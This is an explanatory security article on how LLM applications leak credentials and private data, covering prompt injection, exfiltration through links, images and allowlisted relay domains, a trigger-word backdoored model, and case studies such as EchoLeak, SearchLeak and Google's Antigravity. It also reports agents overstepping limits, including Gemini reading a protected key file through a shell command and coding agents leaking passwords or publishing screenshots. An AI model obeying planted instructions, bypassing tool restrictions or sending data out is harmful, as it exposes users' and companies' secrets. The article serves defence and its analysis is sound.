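# Credential theft and data exfiltration through LLM applications, and how cloud monitoring reports them

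## Where an LLM application holds credentials and private data

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An *LLM application*, such as a chatbot, office assistant or coding assistant, is software that passes text to an LLM and uses the output. Companies connect these applications to their document stores, ticket systems and databases so that the applications can use the information in them. These connections also let the model read passwords, access keys and personal records, and a person who can influence what the model reads can sometimes extract that data. Security teams use the term *exfiltration* for moving data to a place where an unauthorised party can read it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose clouds host many LLM applications, sell monitoring tools that look for exfiltration. When a tool detects suspicious activity, it sends the security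 team an *alert*, a message containing the evidence.

A *credential*, or secret, is a value that grants access to a system. It may be a password, an API key (a long string that one program presents to another to identify itself), an access token, or a connection string, which combines a database's address, user name and password in one line. Following a single request shows how such a value reaches a language model.

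### One request through a company chatbot

Suppose an employee asks the company chatbot why last night's billing export failed, and wants it to open a ticket about the failure.

The *system prompt* contains instructions that the developer writes and the application puts before every conversation, such as what the bot is for, what tone to use and which systems it may consult. It goes into the *context window*, all the text the model processes at one time. Developers sometimes include a key or password in the system prompt as well, usually because the model needs it for a task and this is the quickest way to supply it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) describe the practice as routine. They planted three secrets in a system prompt and ran an automated attacker against it, with no defence beyond each model's default safety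 settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three within ten rounds of ten attempts each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all three but took far longer, with its worst leak at round 300. Most of the authors work for a company that sells this kind of testing, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Even so, developers would be wise to assume that a persistent user can read anything in the system prompt.

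The application is a program on a server, and it needs its own credentials. It commonly gets them from configuration files or environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) lists what an intruder can find in a single compromised container that runs a model on Microsoft's cloud: tokens for other services in the same cluster, credentials for the pipeline that builds and deploys the software, and a managed identity that can give access to the cloud account's controls.

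None of that starts out in the context window, but it can get there if the model has a tool that reads files. Microsoft (2026) found such a case in an automated GitHub workflow that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The workflow removed secrets from the environment before running shell commands, but the file-reading tool had no such restriction and could open a system file that lists the environment variables, including an API key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

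Employees also enter credentials and private data into the chat themselves. They paste a key because it is part of a command that fails and they want help fixing it. They paste personal data just as readily. When an employee asks about a failed billing record, copying the whole record, with the customer's name, address and account number, is quicker than picking out the one line that matters.

The model was not trained on the company's internal wiki, so the application retrieves relevant documents or records, called *grounding data*, and adds them to the context window for the model to answer from. If the application built its search index through an account that can read everything, and does not check the rights of the person asking, an intern's question can bring up a salary sheet. Checking those rights protects only files whose permissions are set correctly. Many documents are open to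 a whole company because someone once chose the widest sharing option. Nobody noticed while the files were hard to find, but a chatbot makes finding them easy.

Those documents also contain credentials. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in chat, ticketing and wiki tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It rated 56.7% of those incidents critical, compared with 43.7% of the incidents found only in code. GitGuardian attributes the difference to people sharing keys in these tools during outages and urgent troubleshooting, without the reviews that code goes through. Companies are also likely to connect these tools to their chatbots.

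To find out why the export failed, the application has to query the billing system. It does this with a *tool call*, a structured request from the model that makes the application act, for example by fetching a page or querying a database. The result is added as text to everything else in the context window. An *agent* is an LLM application in which the model chooses and runs actions through tools.

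Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024, in which a small program called an MCP server connects the agent to each outside service. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which work until someone cancels them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue tokens that grant less access and expire sooner. Static keys are often stored in a configuration file next to the code.

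Tool results can also contain more than the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied "skills", add-on packages that combine written instructions for the model with scripts for the computer to run. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched the code and descriptions for signs of credentials, and ran the suspicious ones in a sealed environment stocked with fake credentials. They confirmed leakage in 520 skills, or 3.1%. The largest cause was programmers' habit of printing values to the screen while debugging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities rather than deliberate malice. In an ordinary program, the printed line stays on the developer's own machine. But agent frameworks capture printed output and feed it into the context window, so a user can ask the model to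 repeat a key that a script has printed.

Next, the model writes its answer and the application displays it. The reply is the most obvious *outbound channel*, which is any route by which data can leave the application. Links in the reply are also outbound channels, as are images that the chat window loads from an address the model wrote. Tool calls are too, since outside contractors may be able to see the ticket that the bot opens. Companies can apply *data loss prevention* (DLP) rules at these points to detect sensitive data in use or in transit and log, mask or block it.

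The text remains stored after the conversation ends. The application keeps a history so that the employee can scroll back, and some applications store a memory of earlier conversations to use in later ones. Developers keep debugging logs of prompts and tool results to find faults. The platform may also write *audit records*, which are log entries showing who did what, when, and to which resource. Audit records don't necessarily contain the conversation, but debugging logs often do, and the people who can open them may have no right to see the documents quoted there.

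### From a pasted key to a stolen account

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) arranges these places into a chain of five stages. The billing example fits the chain well.

1. **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters the system. The employee pastes the export job's database key into the chat, or a developer has already written one into a prompt template, a source file or an MCP configuration.
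2. **Propagation.** The software copies it. The key is now in the context window and the conversation history, and it may also be in execution logs, in memory, in the search index, in code that the model generated and in the text of error messages.
3. **Trigger.** Something causes disclosure or misuse. Often this is *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model and indirect if it sits in content the model reads. Ordinary model error can do the same damage with no attacker present.
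4. **Execution.** Someone uses the key. Depending on its privileges, it permits reading, writing, deleting, publishing, running up a bill, or moving on to other systems.
5. **Persistence.** The key goes on working outside the original agent, user and session, because the service accepts it from anyone who presents it.

The chain is a way of organising the problem rather than a finding, and its authors work for a company whose credential vault they test in the same paper. The chain's most useful point, which does not depend on the vault, is that no attacker appears until the third stage. By then the key may exist in half a dozen places, and deleting the chat message removes only one copy.

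Kenney and colleagues also describe what hiding the key can and cannot achieve. If no reusable credential enters the text that the model sees or the environment in which the agent's code runs, most of the copying in the second stage is impossible. In the fourth stage, however, an agent that holds no key can still delete records if the application lets it request deletions, so an attacker who controls its instructions does not need to see the key.

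### Revoking a key, recalling a record

Detectors report both credentials and personal data by *sensitive information type*, a named category such as "credit card number" or "API key". Google calls this an infoType, and Amazon calls it a PII (personally identifiable information) entity type. Credentials and personal data need very different responses after a leak.

Until its owner revokes it, a stolen credential can give access to systems that were not part of the leak. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of the agent software OpenClaw. One was an access token for the note-taking service Notion that exposed a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation. Another set of credentials gave full control of a financial technology start-up's server cluster. Judging how serious a token leak is therefore requires knowing what the token can access.

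Owners often do not revoke exposed credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. It says keys are hard to replace because teams have copied them into build systems, container images and other teams' settings, and changing every copy risks breaking something. Taking the exposed file offline does not revoke the credentials in it. When GitGuardian scanned container registries that their owners had left open to the internet, about 18% of the registries became inaccessible within weeks, but in several instances their credentials still worked.

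Nobody can revoke a home address or a diagnosis. Once a stranger has read it, the company can only inform the person concerned and try to limit further spread. A few kinds of data fall in between, such as card numbers, which a bank can replace. This affects how urgent each kind of alert is, because quick action can still make a leaked credential harmless, whereas a security team has to do most of what it can to protect personal data before a leak.

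### How many credentials are exposed

Kenney and colleagues quote GitGuardian's count of 23,770,171 secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2024. GitGuardian's newest edition reports 28,649,024 for 2025 and gives the rise as 34%. McDaniel (2026) still used that figure in *GitGuardian Agents Analysis* in October 2026.

Those numbers seem inconsistent, because going from 23.8 million to 28.6 million is a rise of about 21%. The discrepancy comes from a change in the detector. For the 2026 edition, GitGuardian improved its filter for harmless strings that look like secrets and applied it to data back to 2021. Its chart now shows 21 million for 2024, nearly three million fewer than before. The growth is also less alarming than it looks, because public commits on GitHub rose by about 43% in 2025, so the number of secrets per commit fell by roughly 6%.

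GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. The total was 81% higher than the year before, though part of the rise may reflect better coverage, since GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services. It also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, and partly blames official setup guides, several of which show users how to put a key directly in the file.

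GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the commits that developers made with Claude Code in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code rate peaked in the summer and had fallen to the human level by December, so the annual average overstates the rate at the end of the year. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers still decide what to publish.

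A more recent study does trace a leak to the design of a tool. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command, and the user can tell it not to ask again. It then saves the approved command verbatim as a rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the command contained a database password, the file will too, and developers often publish the whole folder. The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files in November 2026. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 held 1,379 secrets. Including older versions of the files, shared settings and saved conversation transcripts, it found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

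Only about one file in a hundred held a secret, but the risk grows with use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with current models, which places the cause in how the program stores approvals, so a better model would not fix it. Anthropic's head of Claude Code has said the company is considering a way to remove secrets from the file.

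The table sets these counts beside others from GitGuardian, with the number of secrets that somebody confirmed as working.

| Where the secrets were | Secrets found | Confirmed working | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2025 | 24,008 | 2,117 | GitGuardian |
| Self-hosted code servers and container registries left open to the internet | 80,000 | about 10,000 | GitGuardian |
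| 6,943 machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware | 33,185 | at least 3,760 | GitGuardian |
| Claude Code settings, their history and transcripts on public GitHub | 2,539 | not tested | IT Post |

Roughly a tenth of the secrets worked in each of the three sets that GitGuardian tested. That share is a minimum, because a scanner can test a key only if it knows which service issued it and how to check it with that service, and no such test exists for many passwords and private keys. GitGuardian estimates that a team that attends only to confirmed secrets would miss 46% of the critical ones.

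A vendor's count can show that many credentials are exposed and which kinds are becoming more common, but not how many of them attackers have used. Kenney and colleagues point out that the total also depends on what the detectors cover, what the vendor defines as a secret and how it treats duplicates. GitGuardian acknowledges that its filter may discard some doubtful cases in return for greater confidence in the rest. This gives up some *recall* (the share of real leaks that are flagged) for *precision* (the share of flags that are real leaks). GitGuardian also sells the remedy, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Some comes from *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), an academic study that ran an automated code analysis on 10,655 MCP servers and found leaked tokens, API keys passed along to other places, and login details in plain text.

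These counts all cover credentials in code, in files and on machines, and none measures how many keys have leaked through chatbot replies.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

An outsider can use a key exposed in a wiki page only if something fetches it for them, and prompt injection can make the chatbot do that. This weakness comes from how a model receives its input.

A model receives its context window as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The markers that show where the system prompt ends and where a user's message or a tool result begins are also tokens in that sequence. Training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt than a sentence in a retrieved document, but no separate software enforces this. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares the problem to SQL injection,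 an old attack on websites that pasted a visitor's text into a database command. A visitor could type part of a command and get the database to run it. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, because it processes documents and instructions in the same way.

Labelling the text helps somewhat. In one test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off, Deep and colleagues wrapped the user's input in tags and instructed the model to treat anything inside them as data. In another, they told the model that the system prompt had the highest priority and that the user's text ranked below it. An automated attack defeated the tags at round 84 and the ranking at round 247. These were direct attacks, typed into the chat, but Kenney and colleagues take a similar view of indirect attacks, which they say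 no published defence fully prevents.

The model also shouldn't ignore every instruction outside the system prompt, because some of them are useful. For example, a wiki page about the billing export may contain the line "restart the scheduler, then run the job again", which an employee would want the model to use. Whether a sentence is a helpful procedure or an attack often depends on who wrote it and why, which may not be clear from the words alone.

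### Three conditions for exfiltration

The model may follow a stranger's instructions, so the risk depends on what those instructions could achieve. According to Willison, theft becomes possible when an application combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Removing any one of the three makes the billing chatbot much safer. Without private data, an attacker who takes control of the conversation finds nothing worth stealing. If every document and message comes from people the company trusts, nobody can plant instructions, though the bot may still leak data by mistake. Without an outbound channel, planted text can make the bot give wrong answers but can't make it send data out. With all three, a customer can write instructions into a support ticket, the bot can read them while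 investigating the failed export, and its next link or tool call can send an account number to the customer's server. Willison was writing about a real example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed.

The conditions are easier to meet when the attacker is the user. The user's message is the untrusted content and the reply is the outbound channel, so a public chatbot meets all three conditions at launch if its system prompt contains a key.

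Microsoft is more cautious about agents that handle code. It advises treating a workflow that reads untrusted content from GitHub as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or external communication channels. The stricter rule makes sense for software that changes often, because a workflow that meets two of the conditions may meet the third once someone adds a tool. It also allows for channels that developers overlook. Few would count automatic image loading as an external communication channel, yet each image request goes to an address that can contain data.

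## How attackers extract data through an LLM application

To steal data through an LLM application, an attacker has to make the application retrieve the data, then get the data somewhere they can read it. Attackers can do each step in several ways and combine these methods freely. For example, an instruction hidden in an email can make the application send data out through a link, an image or a tool call.

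### Ways to make the application retrieve data

The simplest way for an attacker to extract data is to ask for it. If the application doesn't check access rights, a customer can ask a support bot about another customer's order and get an answer. The attacker doesn't have to trick the model, and the conversation looks normal.

An attacker can also make a request appear to come from somebody else. Some applications accept a question in a web address, so a link can open the chat and submit the question immediately. The attacker's question then runs with the access rights of whoever clicked the link. Browser extensions can also be used to fake a user's request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The assistant waits for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold found that it did not check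 whether a person had clicked. Another extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it then read the data silently.

An attacker with no access to the conversation can leave instructions where the application will read them. Willison describes how the security firm Zenity did this to Cursor, a coding assistant. Many companies turn customers' emails into support tickets and automatically copy those tickets into Jira, where developers track their work, so Zenity sent its instructions by email. When a developer asked Cursor to look at the resulting ticket, Cursor followed the instructions at least some of the time, found an access token in the company's code and sent it to an outside website. The developer had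 little reason to suspect that a stranger had written a ticket in the company's own system.

Cursor's makers called this a known issue and advised users to connect the assistant only to sources of trusted content. Willison doubts that this is practical, because outsiders' text reaches company systems in so many ways. Users often can't see an attacker's instructions. The browser company Brave wrote instructions in an image in text too faint for a person to notice, and Perplexity's Comet browser followed them when a user submitted a screenshot.

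A tool can be malicious. Its description and results both enter the model's context window, so its author can put instructions for the model in either. The author may also receive whatever the model passes to the tool, such as the full text of a contract sent for translation. If the tool runs on the user's machine, its code can read files there without involving the model.

### A model with a hidden trigger

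All of these attacks work on an ordinary model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that uses a model trained to steal. The attacker takes an open-source model that anyone may retrain and republish, trains it to steal data, and advertises it as a specialist assistant, such as one for people who stream video. The attacker then waits for users to download it. The attacker also runs a server that poses as a search or documentation service.

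The theft starts when a user's question contains certain ordinary words. For the streaming assistant these might be "OBS" and "Twitch", a recording program and a streaming site, anywhere in the question and in any order. The model then uses a tool to look up what the application remembers about the user, such as name, location and contact details. It encodes the result, sends it in a web request that looks like a search, and then answers the question helpfully. Zhang and Pei generated 2,500 training examples for each combination of trigger words to teach the model this sequence. They mixed in ordinary questions and answers so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time.

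They tested three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in three subject areas: streaming, Alzheimer's care, and courses on AI. Each test used 1,000 questions with trigger words and 5,000 general ones. Between 94.3% and 98.8% of the triggered questions led to a theft, depending on the model, the subject and the number of trigger words. When the attack used two or more trigger words, at most 0.3% of the general questions also led to a theft. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by about 0.9%, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

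The attacker's server can also reply, and the application treats its reply as a search result. Zhang and Pei used this to steer the conversation towards details they did not yet have. When the server just added a request for the user's location to its reply, the application's ranking step and safety filter stopped most of the replies. With NeMo Guardrails as the filter, 40.3% got through, and with LLM Guard, 27.1%. Zhang and Pei then trained a second model to work the same request into factual text, and the figures rose to 86.7% and 81.2%. Both filters examined only incoming text, not the outgoing request that carried the data.

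The estimates of how much a user would reveal over a whole conversation are weaker. Zhang and Pei estimate that a user would reveal about 7.8 of 10 personal details after five turns if they answer every follow-up question, and 2.6 if they have a 50% chance of continuing at each turn. These figures were calculated, not observed in conversations, and they don't match the formula printed with them. With the paper's own success rates, the formula gives about 5 to 6.5 details for a user who answers every question.

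Back-Reveal needs an agent that can read stored personal data and send requests to any address. Such agents are common among people who run open models on their own machines, and less common in hosted services that fix the list of allowed connections. Zhang and Pei worked in a sealed environment with invented users and did not release the models. Their results are good evidence that an attacker could build such a model, but don't show whether anyone has. They also complicate Willison's three conditions, because a company could keep every untrusted document away from its agent and still lose data if the model itself is untrustworthy.

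### Deployments left open

Some attackers don't need to trick an agent, because a company has put it on the internet without a password. In May 2026 Microsoft reported, based on what its monitoring service Defender for Cloud had observed in customers' systems, that 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure and let people use them without logging in. Some of these servers gave access to HR systems, ticketing systems and private code. MCP supports access checks but doesn't require them. The insecure servers also carried out requests with their own permissions instead of those of the person or agent making the request, so a stranger could reach whatever the server could.

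Microsoft gives three examples of programs that shipped without a login by default. All of them can run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of servers.

The worst case was Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines. Its default installation on Kubernetes exposed a web page to the internet where anyone could run commands through an account with almost complete control of the cluster. Attackers were already exploiting this when Microsoft found it. Mage AI has since turned on authentication by default.

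The other two programs, kagent and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, are not public by default. If someone makes them public, a visitor can obtain the API keys for the AI services they use. In kagent, which runs agents that help administer a cluster, the visitor can get the keys just by asking for them. AutoGen Studio displays the keys in plain text.

Microsoft sells the product that detects these mistakes and reports the 15% figure without saying how many servers it examined. The findings about individual programs are easier to trust because anyone can install a program and check whether it requires a login.

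### Leaks without an attacker

A coding assistant can also disclose passwords while trying to complete its task. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported such a case on 22 November. During a routine code review, an assistant could not find a configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked working passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked values included production passwords and access tokens for HR data. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one can easily repeat such a mistake. The assistant admitted the leak, but models can describe their own past actions wrongly, so a team deciding which passwords to replace would also need logs.

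These assistants can read so widely because of how developers run them. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, says a coding agent usually has the developer's own file permissions and credentials, with nothing between the model's decision and the command that carries it out.

In a much larger accident, AI agents published internal screenshots in public GitHub repositories. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes research by the security company Glow, which found more than 13,000 of these images from developers at over 300 organisations. Some showed customer billing records and an internal payments console. Developers had asked their agents to change something on a screen and show how it looked before and after. GitHub's command-line program could not attach a picture to a proposed code change, so the agents created new public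 repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory.

Companies had little chance of noticing. Glow found that 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, which a check of the company's own GitHub account would not cover. Also, most tools that search code for passwords read only text.

The secrets in the Claude Code settings files that Apiiro searched were also exposed by accident. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full approved command in the project folder by default. InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 unique secrets in 23,276 repositories, and that 5,343 of the secrets worked at the time. GitGuardian's total is twelve times Apiiro's, but the two companies probably did not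 search the same set of files. In 263 repositories, the agent or its automated GitHub workflow had made the commit that contained the secrets, so the developer may never have reviewed it.

### Ways for the data to leave

An attacker who is using the application can read the extracted data in its reply. If the attacker is not in the conversation, the application or the victim's browser has to send the data to a server that the attacker can read.

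Attackers can extract data through a link, because a web address can contain data as well as a location, and web servers usually record the full address of every request. If the model writes a customer's account number into a link's address and the user clicks the link, the number appears in the log of the server that receives the request. The user may see only the link's text, such as "view the report", and not the address.

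If the attacker uses an image, the user doesn't have to click anything. Most chat windows display the model's output as a web page, and a browser fetches the images on a page automatically. If the model writes the account number into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the browser sends the number to that server when it displays the reply.

Websites can limit this with a Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which domains a page may load images from. Every domain on the list then has to be safe, which is difficult to ensure, and Willison has collected several failures. Salesforce's Agentforce still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customers' contact details on their own server. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can store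 data sent to it in an image request, so an attacker could collect a user's emails in their own form. Both companies have fixed the problem.

Some services on such lists fetch any web address on request, for example to prepare a preview. The browser contacts the trusted service, which then contacts the attacker's server. Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery, and it is much older than language models.

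Agents can also leak data through their tools. A tool that fetches web pages can send data in the address, just as a link does, and tools that send email or upload files can send much more. Restricting tools to approved destinations has the same problem as the list of image domains. In January 2026 the firm PromptArmor showed this with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files. By default, the agent could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own. The attacker's instructions gave the agent a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account.

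A tool can leak data even if it cannot visit addresses that the model composes. Claude's page-fetching tool had this restriction, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where each link stood for a letter, and the agent spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

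Attackers can also combine channels. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. A message could contain an image hosted on an outside server, and opening the message would send that server any data in the image's address, which could include links that let anyone download the user's files.

The channels differ in who can see the data leave, which matters for monitoring:

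| Channel | What sends the data out | What the user can see | What the company's network can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The application | The data itself | Normal use of the application |
| Clicked link | The user's browser | The link, and its address if they check | A request to the attacker's domain |
| Automatic image | The user's browser | A picture or a broken-image icon | A request to the attacker's domain |
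| Trusted relay | The trusted service's server | A picture or a broken-image icon | A request to the trusted service |
| Tool call | The agent's computer or the AI provider's server | A step in the activity list, if there is one | A request to the destination, or nothing if the agent runs in the provider's cloud |

Network monitoring usually shows less than the table suggests. Encryption hides everything in a web request except the domain, unless the company decrypts its employees' traffic. A security team may see that a browser contacted an unfamiliar website without learning that the URL contained an account number. The application's developer can often see more, because the model has to write the link, image or tool call before any data can leave.

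### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison was discussing when he set out his three conditions. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and Teams chats, and only people inside the organisation can use it. Aim Labs (2025), the research group that found the flaw, nevertheless extracted data from Copilot by sending one email from outside, without the employee having to click anything.

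Microsoft checked incoming text with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection. The classifier missed the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence with requests meant for the employee. Aim Labs expects such messages to remain hard to catch. An injection can take almost any form, and few good collections of real examples exist for training classifiers.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved it. Aim Labs did not know exactly how that search worked, but assumed that it worked like most others, which turn each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that covered many everyday workplace subjects. In its tests, Copilot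 retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

At this point, no safeguard stopped Copilot from putting an outsider's email into the same context window as internal files. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) that draws mainly on Aim Labs' report, treats this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that nothing should have more access than it needs.

The email's instructions made the model choose the most sensitive information in the context window and write it into a web address. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use private data without the user's consent. Because the model chose the data, the attacker did not need to know what the company's files contained. The data at risk included the conversation so far and anything Copilot had retrieved for it.

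Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its replies. Copilot's text-formatting notation allows several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some of them. A link that got through would have worked if the employee clicked it. Aim Labs then had Copilot insert an image instead, and the filter missed that too.

The Content Security Policy blocked the image because the attacker's domain was not on its list of allowed domains. Aim Labs therefore searched the allowed domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site for it to work. It found another in Microsoft Teams that required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams fetched the address that the model had written, which sent the data to the attacker's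 server.

Copilot normally refers to the documents it has used, which might have alerted the employee to the email, but the email's instructions suppressed that reference. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen at most a broken link or image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Little is publicly known about what Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes from outside content the kinds of link and image that its filter had missed, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

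SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which measures what an attacker could have done. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Aim Labs knew of no customer who had lost data. Customers would have found this hard to check themselves, because the only request visible on their networks went from an employee's browser to Microsoft. The request to the attacker came from Teams, so Microsoft was better placed to look for it.

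### SearchLeak

In June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak advisory, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw with much the same result. The flaw, CVE-2026-42824, affected the part of Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis, the security company that found it, describes it in *SearchLeak* (2026).

This attack required one click from the employee. The attacker sent them a link to Copilot's search page with a query in the address. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, tools that block suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms. In Varonis's demonstration, Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, took the subject line of an email and wrote it into the address of an image.

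Microsoft also guarded against this by wrapping Copilot's reply in a code block, so that the browser would display any image instruction as plain text. But Copilot shows its replies while the model is still writing them, and it added the wrapping only when the reply was complete, so the browser had already requested the image.

The Content Security Policy should then have blocked the request, as it did at first with EchoLeak, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given web address, which requires its server to fetch that picture first. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the subject line.

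Microsoft could have found this relay earlier, because Aim Labs published Copilot's list of allowed image domains in its 2025 report, and Bing was on it. Microsoft evidently left Bing on the list when it fixed EchoLeak. Varonis now advises companies to treat any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data exfiltration.

Unlike EchoLeak, which reached Copilot through a document, SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the user's own search box, so a filter that examines only incoming emails and files would not have caught them. An employee has to open the link, which makes SearchLeak somewhat less dangerous and partly explains its lower score. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical but scores it at 6.5 out of 10. It also states that nobody had exploited the flaw, that Microsoft had fully mitigated it, and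 that customers did not need to act.

Varonis argues that the attack could have reached anything the employee could open, including salary information and acquisition plans. This is plausible because Copilot searches with the employee's permissions, but the published demonstration extracted only a subject line. Some services put login codes in subject lines, so a subject line can be enough to take over an account.

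### Cloud keys in a coding assistant

Both Copilot flaws exposed whatever was in an employee's mail and files. In a case from November 2025, PromptArmor, whose report Willison quotes, specifically targeted credentials by attacking Google's Antigravity, a program for writing software with Google's Gemini models.

PromptArmor began the attack by hiding instructions, in type one pixel high, on a web page that offered a guide to connecting a business system. A developer might have Antigravity read the page when asking for help with that system. The instructions were for Gemini to collect samples of the developer's code and the keys to the developer's Amazon cloud account.

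Those keys were in a file that Antigravity's file-reading tools would not open, because the project's settings marked it as private. Gemini reasoned that it could read the file with an ordinary system command instead, and did so. Microsoft found the reverse problem in the Claude Code workflow, where shell commands ran without secrets but the file-reading tool could still reach them. In both products, restricting one tool did little to protect data that another tool could reach.

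Antigravity then used its built-in browser to open a web address containing the keys. The browser could visit only approved domains, but the default list included a developer testing site where anyone can create a page and see every request sent to it. PromptArmor could read the keys there.

Google's response differed from Microsoft's. When PromptArmor's report came out, Google already listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix, so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting it. Another researcher had told Google that Antigravity could also leak data through images, and Google had classed that as intended behaviour.

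Stealing cloud keys can also do more lasting damage than the two Copilot attacks. An attacker who obtained a subject line through SearchLeak would have had to repeat the attack to get more, whereas an attacker with stolen keys can keep using them without a second attack. The developer may not know that the keys were stolen.

### Attacks by criminals in 2026

Researchers carried out EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Antigravity attack to demonstrate the flaws. There is much less evidence that criminals steal data in the same way.

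The broadest search for prompt injection came from Google in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched blogs, forums and other static sites in an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google looked for known prompt injection patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, removed false positives with Gemini and human reviewers. The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious attacks.

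Some of the malicious pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Another example involved the folder where a computer keeps its server login keys. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed, and it found few attacks that used the exfiltration methods researchers had published in 2025. *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026) quotes Google's conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

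Google's search would have missed the attacks that worry companies most because it covered only public web pages. The instructions in Aim Labs' EchoLeak attack arrived by email, and Zenity's arrived in a support ticket. The search also looked for known patterns, so it could also have missed text like the EchoLeak email, which got past a classifier because it resembled normal correspondence. The study is good evidence that the public web held few sophisticated attacks in early 2026, but it provides little evidence about attacks in company mailboxes.

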